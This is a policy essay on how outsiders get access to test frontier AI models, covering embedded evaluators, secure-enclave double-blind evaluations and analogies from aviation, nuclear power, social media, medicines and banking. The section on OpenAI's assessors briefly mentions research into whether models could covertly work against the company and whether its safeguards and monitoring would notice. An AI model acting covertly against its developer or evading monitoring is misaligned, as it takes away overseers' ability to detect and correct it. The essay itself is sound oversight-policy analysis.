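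Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report, so Anthropic too has let an outsider return after publishing a review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

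Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had then become more open in the negotiations. Anthropic ended up with less control than either company had wanted. This fits the suggestion that developers care more about controlling publication than about secrecy itself, and it suggests that they will give up some of that control if someone bargains for it.

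OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will assess its monitoring.
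- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said OpenAI had not provided the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

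Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are a compromise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

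Employees may be wary of such conversations anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If they are right, a company can sign generous agreements while its staff become less candid, a loss of cooperation that is hard for outsiders to see.

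The pledges also came at an unusual time. Both companies had just had serious incidents, and both signed a White House accord in September that called for outside auditors or evaluators. The companies also picked their evaluators themselves, whereas an institute would pick its own academics. Even so, a company that lets six METR employees publish without a veto would have little apparent reason to refuse to work with AISI because a professor had joined the team under AISI's stricter rules.

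### Academics at AISI have mostly studied public models

AISI's study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in 2025, is a good example of how it works with universities. AISI staff, including research director Chris Summerfield, wrote the paper with academics from Oxford, MIT and elsewhere. They had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some were open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, and the researchers trained some of these further to make them more persuasive. Others were commercial products that the public could already use, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

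The study shows that AISI can share authorship of a major paper with academics. But like AISI's reports on open-weight models, it is very weak evidence about how developers would react to academics testing unreleased models. A study like this would also be hard to fit into a pre-deployment test of a week or two, because recruiting tens of thousands of people takes a long time.

Academics can also do a fair amount without AISI's help by using Inspect, the software framework AISI has released. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring the results. An academic who has all three can repeat the test on an open-weight model without asking its developer. The academic can also train that model not to refuse, to get something like the "helpful only" version that AISI asks companies for.

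An academic can test only the public version of a closed model, as an ordinary customer subject to the developer's terms of use. Inspect doesn't include the questions that AISI has kept private, so outsiders could write similar tasks but could not check AISI's score on the originals.

In 2026 AISI added Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. It is useful for spotting an agent that gets the right result by the wrong method. Academics can use it on transcripts they make with public models, but for unreleased models they would need AISI to share its records.

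### How a secure enclave works

Outsiders have studied confidential systems, usually after long legal negotiations, in a secure room or with tight limits on what they could ask. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that these methods are difficult to scale. A secure enclave is a technical alternative that lets a tester run questions on a model without revealing the questions to the developer or the model itself to the tester.

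The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip has a secret key built in at the factory. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. Before sending anything, both sides can check that this fingerprint matches that of the software they agreed to.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing data privately, tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, described it, the process went like this:

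1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and AISI put test questions on another. Each also supplied a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and submitted the code with rules on how it could use the real material and who would get the result.
3. Both organisations read the code, could check the enclave's fingerprint, and approved the test.
4. The real model and questions travelled into the enclave in encrypted form, and the test ran there.
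5. The result went to the researcher who had proposed the test. The enclave then shut down and removed whatever was left.

The process took about 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including only 71 seconds of waiting for the computers. But neither side risked a real secret. The model was GPT-2, an old public model standing in for Anthropic's own, and the questions were five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would not accept for an unreleased model. OpenMined itself later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had not reached the main goal of protecting both sides' actual confidential material.

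CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the two will study ways to test AI systems when the models, data or questions must stay confidential, and that the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports no results.

### The first test with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced the first enclave test of a company's own model in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks, supplied one set of questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

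This time each side could also hide part of its code from the other. Hidden code might copy the other side's secrets and send them out, so OpenMined limited it to operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A reviewer can then be fairly confident that the code is safe without learning exactly what it does.

Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that works on auditing AI, decrypted and judged the model's answers to the MLCommons questions. An enclave can therefore release much more than a score, if both sides agree. Academics could, in principle, get the answers and rescore them.

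Double-blind evaluation also benefits developers, because people have more reason to believe a good result if Google, for example, can show that its model could not have seen the questions beforehand. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen them to a student who has peeked at the exam. In the worked example of a developer's decision, double-blind evaluation would add to credibility and reduce the expected loss from leaks.

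Several things are still unproven:

- **Scale.** Flash-Lite is a small model that Google had already released, and it ran on a machine with one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model.
- **Hidden code.** Google could not easily rewrite all its proprietary software to use approved operations, so nobody outside could inspect or restrict some of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
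- **Google's role.** An enclave is supposed to keep secrets from the cloud provider unless the provider colludes with the chip maker. Here the cloud provider was Google, which was also the party that must not see the questions. Google's services helped to verify the enclave too.
- **Software faults.** The security firm Trail of Bits audited a different enclave system, built by Meta for WhatsApp, before its launch. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it reported several flaws that compromised users' privacy. Meta fixed them, but another new system may well have its own.

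Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main obstacle. This is a particular problem for academics, since a small university team has no legal department devoted to such agreements. An institute could help by negotiating one standard agreement for many researchers to use.

Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. A fixed list of questions is easy to approve in advance, but a tester trying to break a safeguard changes the attack after every answer and might need a fresh approval whenever the code changes. The developer also learns nothing from an attack it cannot see unless the tester reports it afterwards, and Anthropic has said it values this feedback. An enclave also does not stop a researcher from publishing an embarrassing conclusion, which may be what a developer fears most.

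### More researchers, more security risks

The most detailed study of the security problem comes from a taskforce run by RUSI, the defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three online workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in total. It lists seven risks of letting outsiders test closed models: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended.

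The paper finds no widely accepted framework for matching each kind of test to the access it needs and the risks that access brings. Companies set their own rules, and many restrict access as a precaution. The paper proposes shared tiers of access, along with familiar security rules such as giving people only the access they need and setting an end date for it.

This is probably the best support for the claim that admitting more people increases risk. Each extra researcher adds a password that could be stolen and an account that someone must remember to close. Although Google supported the project, some critics of closed testing, including Robert Trager, took part in the taskforce, so one can't dismiss its concerns as the developers' excuses.

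However, Hurel and colleagues organised the risks by depth of access and the attacker's skill, not by how many people have access. Ten academics who can only send prompts may well be less dangerous than one who can copy the weights. The severity ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The ratings can't be used to estimate whether the chance of a leak would go from 2% to 3% or to 8%, the difference between deep and shallow access in the worked example.

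The paper also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. It does not assess having a government institute supervise outside researchers on the institute's own computers, which should be safer than letting each university connect to the developer.

Charnock and colleagues thought that evaluators were unlikely to leak information, but they pointed out that people who assess several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that no password policy can remove. Reuters reported that AI companies had the same worry about evaluators who work inside their offices. The risk applies to academics, since many of them consult for companies or later take jobs there, but also to an institute's permanent staff.

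Some safeguards against these risks are cheap. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and escorts for visitors. OpenAI used escorts and its own devices for METR and Redwood, and Anthropic separated METR's embedded team from its colleagues. An institute could use all of these safeguards with academics.

No single safeguard protects the developer from every risk. Vetting and enclaves make leaks less likely but don't make a bad result less embarrassing. Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix a fault but doesn't address model theft. Factual review without a veto lets the developer correct mistakes and ask for the removal of real secrets, while the researchers keep control of their conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this.

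| Safeguard | Developer's cost that it lowers | Scientific value that it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of researchers | Leaks and misuse by careless or dishonest people | Fewer and less varied researchers, especially newcomers and foreigners |
| Delayed publication | Attackers using a fault before the developer fixes it; early news of a launch | Results arrive late, perhaps after a newer model has replaced the one tested |
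| Factual review without veto | Errors in the report; accidental release of trade secrets | Readers can't check redacted evidence, and reviews take time |
| Secure enclave | Theft of the model; exposure of its code | Testers can't easily adapt attacks as they go or explore the model's internals |
| Supervised work on the developer's or institute's devices | Stray copies of confidential material | Researchers can't keep full records for others to check, and few can take part at once |

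## Aviation, nuclear power and social media: voluntary sharing with outside scrutiny

METR's team has been inside Anthropic for a few months at most, which is too short to show whether a company will stay willing to host outsiders. Other fields have much longer records. American pilots have been reporting their own mistakes to a government agency for 50 years, nuclear operators have shared accounts of their failures since shortly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and Facebook agreed in 2018 to let academics study its data.

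The table compares these arrangements with AI testing on the points that matter most for the analogy.

| | Who supplies the information | Could a publisher hide the source? | What outsiders see | Could the authorities get it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Individuals, about 100,000 reports a year | Yes | A public database of accounts without names | Rarely |
| Airlines' safety programmes | Airlines and their staff | Often | Totals and summaries | Some of it |
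| Nuclear operators' institute | A few dozen utilities at most | Rarely | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Facebook's academic projects | One company | No | Published papers and limited data | Not in the US |
| AI safety institutes | A handful of developers | Rarely | Whatever the institute publishes | Not the institutes |

### Fifty years of pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

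The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA, the American private pilots' association, says in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA recognised people would not trust a programme run by the body that punishes them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it anything that went wrong or nearly did.

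In return for reporting a violation, a pilot can avoid a fine or a suspended certificate, though the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified. The pilot must also have reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years.

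NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report to clear up details. They then remove anything that would identify a person or a company and destroy the original report. The accounts they select for full analysis go into a public database, which has been searchable online since 2006 and had been searched more than 420,000 times by April 2026.

None of this seems to have deterred reporters. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The annual total was 90,100 in 2014, 107,879 in 2019 and 106,087 (about 8,800 a month) in 2023. By 2026 NASA put the usual figure above 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 that February. The only sharp fall in the past decade came in 2020, when reports dropped by 39% to 65,656, which NASA (2021) attributed to reduced flying in the pandemic.

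These figures show that people file many reports even though anonymised versions are published. They don't show that publication encourages reporting, because people can now report online and airlines forward reports from their own programmes. Pilots also want the immunity, so some would presumably report even if they disliked the database.

Outsiders see only the reports that NASA's staff fully process and post, which were about 20% of the total, according to an undated article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation. Linda Connell, the NASA official who directed the system, complained that its funding had been flat since 1997. Researchers can't use these reports to work out how common a mistake is, and they can't check an analyst's version against the original, which no longer exists. Academics made little use of the searches that NASA's staff will run on request, though they could search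 the online database themselves. Of 230 requested searches between 2014 and 2023, two were for educational institutions, one for a research organisation and one for a student.

ASRS is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone who wants more openness, but it is also the least like AI testing. It receives 100,000 reports a year, which helps keep each pilot anonymous, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an institute announced that an unnamed, unreleased model had broken into a hardened network in November, people who follow the industry would probably guess the company within two or three tries.

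The separation between NASA and the FAA is more useful to copy. AISI already resembles NASA, since it can't punish anyone. CAISI belongs to the department that banned Anthropic's models in June 2026, so a developer has much more reason to be nervous about confiding in it than a pilot has about confiding in NASA. The Commerce Department could promise not to base an export order on a fault that a developer had reported voluntarily. That might encourage more candour than keeping academics out, though the promise would be hard to keep if the fault let strangers make a weapon. The FAA excludes accidents and crimes from its own promise.

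### Airlines' safety programmes stay closed

Airlines also give the FAA information as companies. Many analyse the data their aircraft record on every flight, a practice called flight operational quality assurance. Many also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report mistakes to a small committee that includes the FAA and the employer.

A 1996 law, 49 U.S.C. 40123, forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily supplied safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying such information, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. A regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, sets out how the FAA decides which programmes to protect. It lets the agency release summaries without names and act on the information to correct a danger.

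The statute's reasoning is close to the argument against opening AI institutes. But the FAA, which wants the data, decides whether disclosure would discourage suppliers, and it can do so before any supplier has stopped sharing.

Participation has been healthy. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that the Air Charter Safety Foundation's ASAP received 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. Of these, 16% involved pilots straying from their assigned altitude. Outsiders can read totals like these but not the reports themselves. Nobody knows whether the airlines would have stopped taking part if the FAA had published everything, because the FAA has never done so.

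The closed programmes also contribute to the open one, because NASA receives some ASAP reports electronically and can add them to its public database after removing the identities. The people who have to fix a problem can therefore use a confidential account of it, while the public sees an anonymous one. An AI institute could try this with some of its test records. Removing names makes an account of a missed altitude harmless, but a transcript that shows how to defeat a safeguard remains just as dangerous.

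### The nuclear industry's private reports

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread the lessons of accidents and near misses. INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. Since 1982 it has shared its reports on particular incidents with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on the understanding that the NRC won't pass them on.

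Every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but secrecy is only part of the reason. The NRC can order its licensees to hand over information, and utilities know that if their own system fails, the NRC will do more of the oversight itself.

The arrangement has left the public with less information about safety problems. In 1991, *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. The NRC's notices were public but INPO's reports were not, so people living near a plant might never have heard of the problem. The public might likewise never hear of a fault that an AI institute reports only to the developer.

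### Critical Mass and the missing evidence

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. INPO warned that it would stop giving the reports to the NRC voluntarily if they became public. The courts took eight years to decide whether that warning justified withholding them.

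Under a 1974 test, commercial information was confidential if disclosing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The first condition is much the same as the claim that developers would confide less in a more open institute. People usually make that claim without having to prove it, but the NRC had to produce evidence in court.

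In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), three D.C. Circuit judges found little evidence that disclosing INPO's reports would harm the sharing of safety information. They found that INPO would keep writing the reports with the same care and sending them to its members whatever the court decided, and the NRC conceded that it could make the plants' operators hand them over. The remaining worry was that plant workers would speak less freely to INPO if the public could read the results, but no worker had testified to that, and it wasn't clear that the workers even knew the reports were confidential. The only evidence came from NRC and INPO officials, whose statements the judges dismissed as "self-interested speculations".

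The judges sent the case back for better evidence, such as testimony from the workers themselves, without concluding that publication was harmless. The lower court had already called the effect on quality an issue that "neither more declarations nor a parade of witnesses could definitively resolve" in advance.

The judges also objected that if a threat to withdraw were enough, suppliers would decide for themselves what the public could read. One of them, Raymond Randolph, accepted the result because precedent bound him, but asked what was wrong with letting suppliers decide. He also thought that disclosure would "surely" make it harder for the government to get information voluntarily. The disagreement is only partly about evidence. Randolph's position is fairly natural if a company owns a document and doesn't have to hand it over, but the other view is more attractive if the document concerns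 a danger to people who had no say in the matter.

The full appeals court threw out the 1991 decision and ruled for the NRC in August 1992, by seven votes to four. Under the new test, described in the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally make that kind of information public. The majority reasoned that the government has an interest in continuing to receive such information. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to provide.

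According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the four dissenting judges objected that the rule departed from precedent, conflicted with the Act's main purpose of disclosure, and applied regardless of what the information was about. Their last objection is a good one, because a blanket rule treats a warning about a reactor the same way as a marketing plan.

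Seven judges took the risk to voluntary supply seriously in the 1992 ruling. But the ruling is poor evidence that the risk was real, because its new test did not require the NRC to prove it. The 1991 decision has no legal force, but its review of the facts is more useful here.

INPO's members resemble AI developers more than pilots do, since they are companies and a knowledgeable reader could often identify the plant. However, the 1991 judges weren't very worried about INPO's threat, partly because the reports would exist anyway and the NRC could demand them. If a developer refuses to let AISI test a model, AISI's results won't exist, and AISI can't order the developer to cooperate. An AI institute therefore has more to lose than the NRC did if a supplier carries out its threat.

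### Freedom of information and a developer's files

Under Critical Mass, much depends on whether a supplier provided information voluntarily. In a dispute that later reached the D.C. Circuit (2001), a lower court treated carmakers' answers to the road safety regulator as voluntary because the regulator had no authority to enforce its request. By that standard, everything an AI developer gives CAISI for testing would be voluntary.

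The distinction matters much less now. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops took in food stamps. The Supreme Court ruled against the newspaper and abandoned the 1974 test. Commercial information is now confidential at least where the owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Nobody has to show that disclosure would hurt the owner or make companies less forthcoming.

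Three justices disagreed in part, according to Willamette Law Online's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Stephen Breyer, writing for them, wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's business.

Internal test results, notes on safeguards and methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities would almost certainly qualify for protection at CAISI, so an academic who requested them would probably get nothing. Even if CAISI wanted to release them, the developer could challenge the release in court. In the Argus Leader case, the government chose not to appeal an order to release the figures, and a grocers' trade group appealed instead.

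The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises federal agencies that information isn't confidential if they tell the supplier in advance that they intend to publish it. CAISI could therefore say in its agreements that it will publish the length of each test and which versions it received.

Information can also stay confidential when it is shared with a limited group. The guidance takes this from an older Supreme Court case about the FBI's informants, which wasn't a ruling on commercial secrets. But INPO's reports also kept their protection in 1992 after going to utilities, suppliers and contractors in several countries. CAISI could therefore probably show a developer's documents to vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement without having to give them to everyone who asked. The Supreme Court left open whether the government must have promised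 confidentiality, but several courts have since decided that a supplier need not prove such a promise, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Exemption 4 protects CAISI's own scores less clearly, because it covers information that the government obtained from somebody else. CAISI could probably still withhold scores that revealed a developer's secrets, and classified results have a separate exemption. Some of its work may also fall under a cooperative research and development agreement, like the one it signed with OpenMined. Another statute lets agencies withhold commercially valuable results from such work for up to five years.

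In Britain, AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 exempts information that a public body got from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. This would probably cover a developer's internal documents. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage somebody's commercial interests, but only where the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The Act also has exemptions for national security.

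Section 41 doesn't fit AISI's own findings well, since AISI produced them itself. To withhold them for a developer's sake, AISI would normally have to argue that publication would do commercial damage and that avoiding this mattered more than informing the public. British law therefore still requires an argument about harm in some cases where American law no longer does. AISI may have to make the same argument to withhold the text of its agreement with a developer, because a British tribunal has held that a contract between a public body and a company is not information that one obtained from the other. Someone who asked for the confidentiality terms might get at least part of them.

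If universities kept a developer's documents on their own computers, people could request copies. The same Act covers most British universities, and state public records laws cover state universities in America. A university that received a request would have to decide which exemptions applied. Developers could reasonably worry about this, but an institute can avoid most of the problem by keeping the documents on its own machines and having academics come there to use them.

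### Academics and Facebook's data

Social Science One, which two American professors founded in 2018, was meant to let academics study Facebook's data without giving the company a veto over what they published. Facebook supplied the data and charitable foundations paid for the research. The company didn't release the main dataset until February 2020, largely because of privacy difficulties, and by then some of the foundations had threatened to pull out. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of part of the data. An Italian academic had found the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published.

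By then some academics connected with Social Science One were working with Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, on a larger project about the 2020 US election. In one experiment, people who had agreed to take part saw posts in date order instead of the algorithm's usual order. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

They had planned to publish in the summer of 2021, but the first four papers came out in July 2023. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that sorting and analysing the data took much longer than the lead researchers expected, and that the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 extended the project. None of this suggests that Meta was stalling. But a two-year delay would make most findings about an AI model useless to anyone deciding whether to release it.

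The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In a commentary in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked him what he meant by that phrase.

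The academics decided how to design the studies and what the results meant. Meta could refuse a study for legal or privacy reasons, and it wouldn't let them invent new features to test. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary employees of Meta, but they thought this would compromise their independence.

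An AI institute could spare academics that choice, because a professor on secondment to AISI could see confidential material without working for the company that owned it. She would still depend on what the company had agreed to give AISI, and would need AISI's permission to publish, but AISI, unlike the company, has no products to defend.

Wagner also described a problem that a contract would struggle to prevent. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. In one case the academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. The academics told the Columbia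 Journalism Review that Meta had given them virtually all the data they requested, but they may not have known what to request.

Meta also had some influence over the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and expected them to show the smallest effects. They may have recommended this order simply because the experiments were the quickest to analyse. The academics agreed to it, but as a result the first headlines were favourable to Meta.

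Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the papers added to the evidence that Meta's platforms were not to blame for polarisation. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Just Security, a law and policy website, called Meta's account a "self-serving distortion". Meta could not veto the papers' conclusions, but as a large company it could easily get its own version into the news. A developer could do the same with an academic's paper about its model, which is one reason to think that it could accept having no veto.

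Meta's motive for taking part is probably relevant to AI. Wagner thought its researchers wanted outside academics mainly because the results would be seen as more credible. In the worked example of a developer's decision, greater credibility was one reason the developer found a few vetted researchers more attractive than a closed institute.

Meta has been less generous to researchers who had no such partnership. In August 2021 it disabled the Facebook accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with the help of volunteers, saying the researchers had broken its privacy rules. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used for years to see which posts were spreading, often with results that embarrassed Facebook. The replacement covers more material in some respects, but most commercial news organisations can't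 use it. EU law now requires large platforms to give researchers some access.

These cuts are the best evidence in any of the three fields that a company will restrict voluntary access after outsiders use it to publish things the company dislikes. Meta gave other reasons in both cases, and some of them may be sincere. The people who lost access were also using it without Meta's supervision, and Meta couldn't influence when they published. The election project, where Meta had agreed terms with a small group, continued even after a Meta executive quarrelled publicly with a journal about the results. But the first papers were fairly comfortable for Meta, so the project is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a paper that blamed Facebook for the attack on the Capitol.

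Of the three fields, social media is the closest to AI testing, because Meta is a single, very large company that could have refused the academics and could not have stayed anonymous. The main difference is that the academics dealt with Meta directly, so they had to choose between independence and raw data, and nobody on their side knew what else to ask for. An AI institute's permanent staff would know much more about what a developer had, because they would have tested its earlier models.

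## Medicines, banks and EU technology law: compulsory access with publication

Facebook could have turned the academics away, but a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union can't refuse the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and a large American bank can't refuse its supervisors. Both sets of regulators publish some of what they learn. Since the companies can't withdraw, any harm from publication should be to the quality of the information they provide. An AI institute would face the same risk if a law let it demand models from developers.

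### Medicines

A company that applies to the EMA hands over its clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages for a single trial. In 2014, outside researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, used such reports to reassess Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. They found that it shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

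The EMA began releasing reports on request in 2010. In 2013 two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued to stop it from releasing documents about their drugs Humira and Esbriet. Rival drug companies had requested the documents, so the fear of helping competitors had some basis. A judge temporarily blocked the releases, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned his orders that November. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after the agency accepted some redactions.

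Under Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, the EMA publishes reports without waiting for a request. The company first submits a copy showing what it wants to black out and explaining how publishing each passage could harm its legitimate economic interests. The agency then accepts or rejects each redaction, and a company that still objects can go to court. The company also has to obscure details that could identify patients. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and non-commercial researchers can download them.

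In the first year, from October 2016, the EMA published reports on 50 medicines, totalling about 1.3 million pages. It accepted only 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and about 130 pages, or 0.01%, had such a redaction. The agency was judging its own decisions, but it rejected so many proposals that the companies were probably asking for much more secrecy than they needed. AI developers have the same incentive to ask for too much when they tell an institute what is confidential.

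Two more companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, asked the courts to presume that such reports were confidential as a whole. The Court of Justice refused in January 2020, although one of its advisers had recommended the presumption. A company must identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. These cases concerned requests for documents, not Policy 0070, but a company fighting publication would face the same difficulty. In the United States, by contrast, the Argus Leader ruling lets companies keep information confidential without showing harm.

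The companies didn't manage to stop the EMA from publishing, but Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam and it lost staff, so in 2018 it suspended the policy for new applications. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and restarted the policy in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contained new active substances. Checking redactions takes a lot of work, and an institute as small as CAISI might struggle to do it even if every developer agreed.

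There is no sign that companies stopped applying. The EMA recommended 82 medicines for approval in 2014, 93 in 2015, 81 in 2016, 92 in 2017 and 84 in 2018. These figures count only successful applications, which take about a year to process. Few companies would give up the European market to keep a trial report private. The figures also don't show whether companies began writing their reports more guardedly.

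The US Food and Drug Administration tried a voluntary version in 2018. It looked for up to nine companies that would let it publish their study reports after approval, but only Janssen took part. Companies will evidently put up with publication in Europe that they won't volunteer for in America. They all still gave the American regulator the reports, because they needed its approval too. The pilot shows that companies dislike publication, but not that publication would make them tell a regulator less.

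Openness is also easier with medicines than with AI models. Patents protect a drug after its trial data are public, and a table of side effects doesn't help anyone build a weapon. An AI institute that copied the EMA's procedure would have to accept danger to the public as a second reason for redaction, and would probably redact much more.

### Banks

American bank supervisors keep their examination reports secret but publish each bank's stress test results. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The first big one, in 2009, covered the 19 largest banks. That May, supervisors announced that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

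This could have caused a panic, but the government had promised to supply the capital if investors wouldn't. An AI institute can't offer similar support to a developer whose model does badly, although it can help fix the fault before publishing its findings.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks would fall short in the 2009 stress tests, but not by how much. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, looked at later tests as well. They measured trading volume and how far each bank's share price moved in either direction, because rises at some banks and falls at others can average out to almost zero even when investors have learned a lot. Both measures were unusually high after the results came out, especially for riskier banks and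 those with more debt.

They also checked whether publication discouraged financial analysts from doing their own research, and found no evidence that it did. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that an institute's reports would lead academics to do less research of their own. It has no bearing on Prescott's worry that bankers would become less frank with their supervisors.

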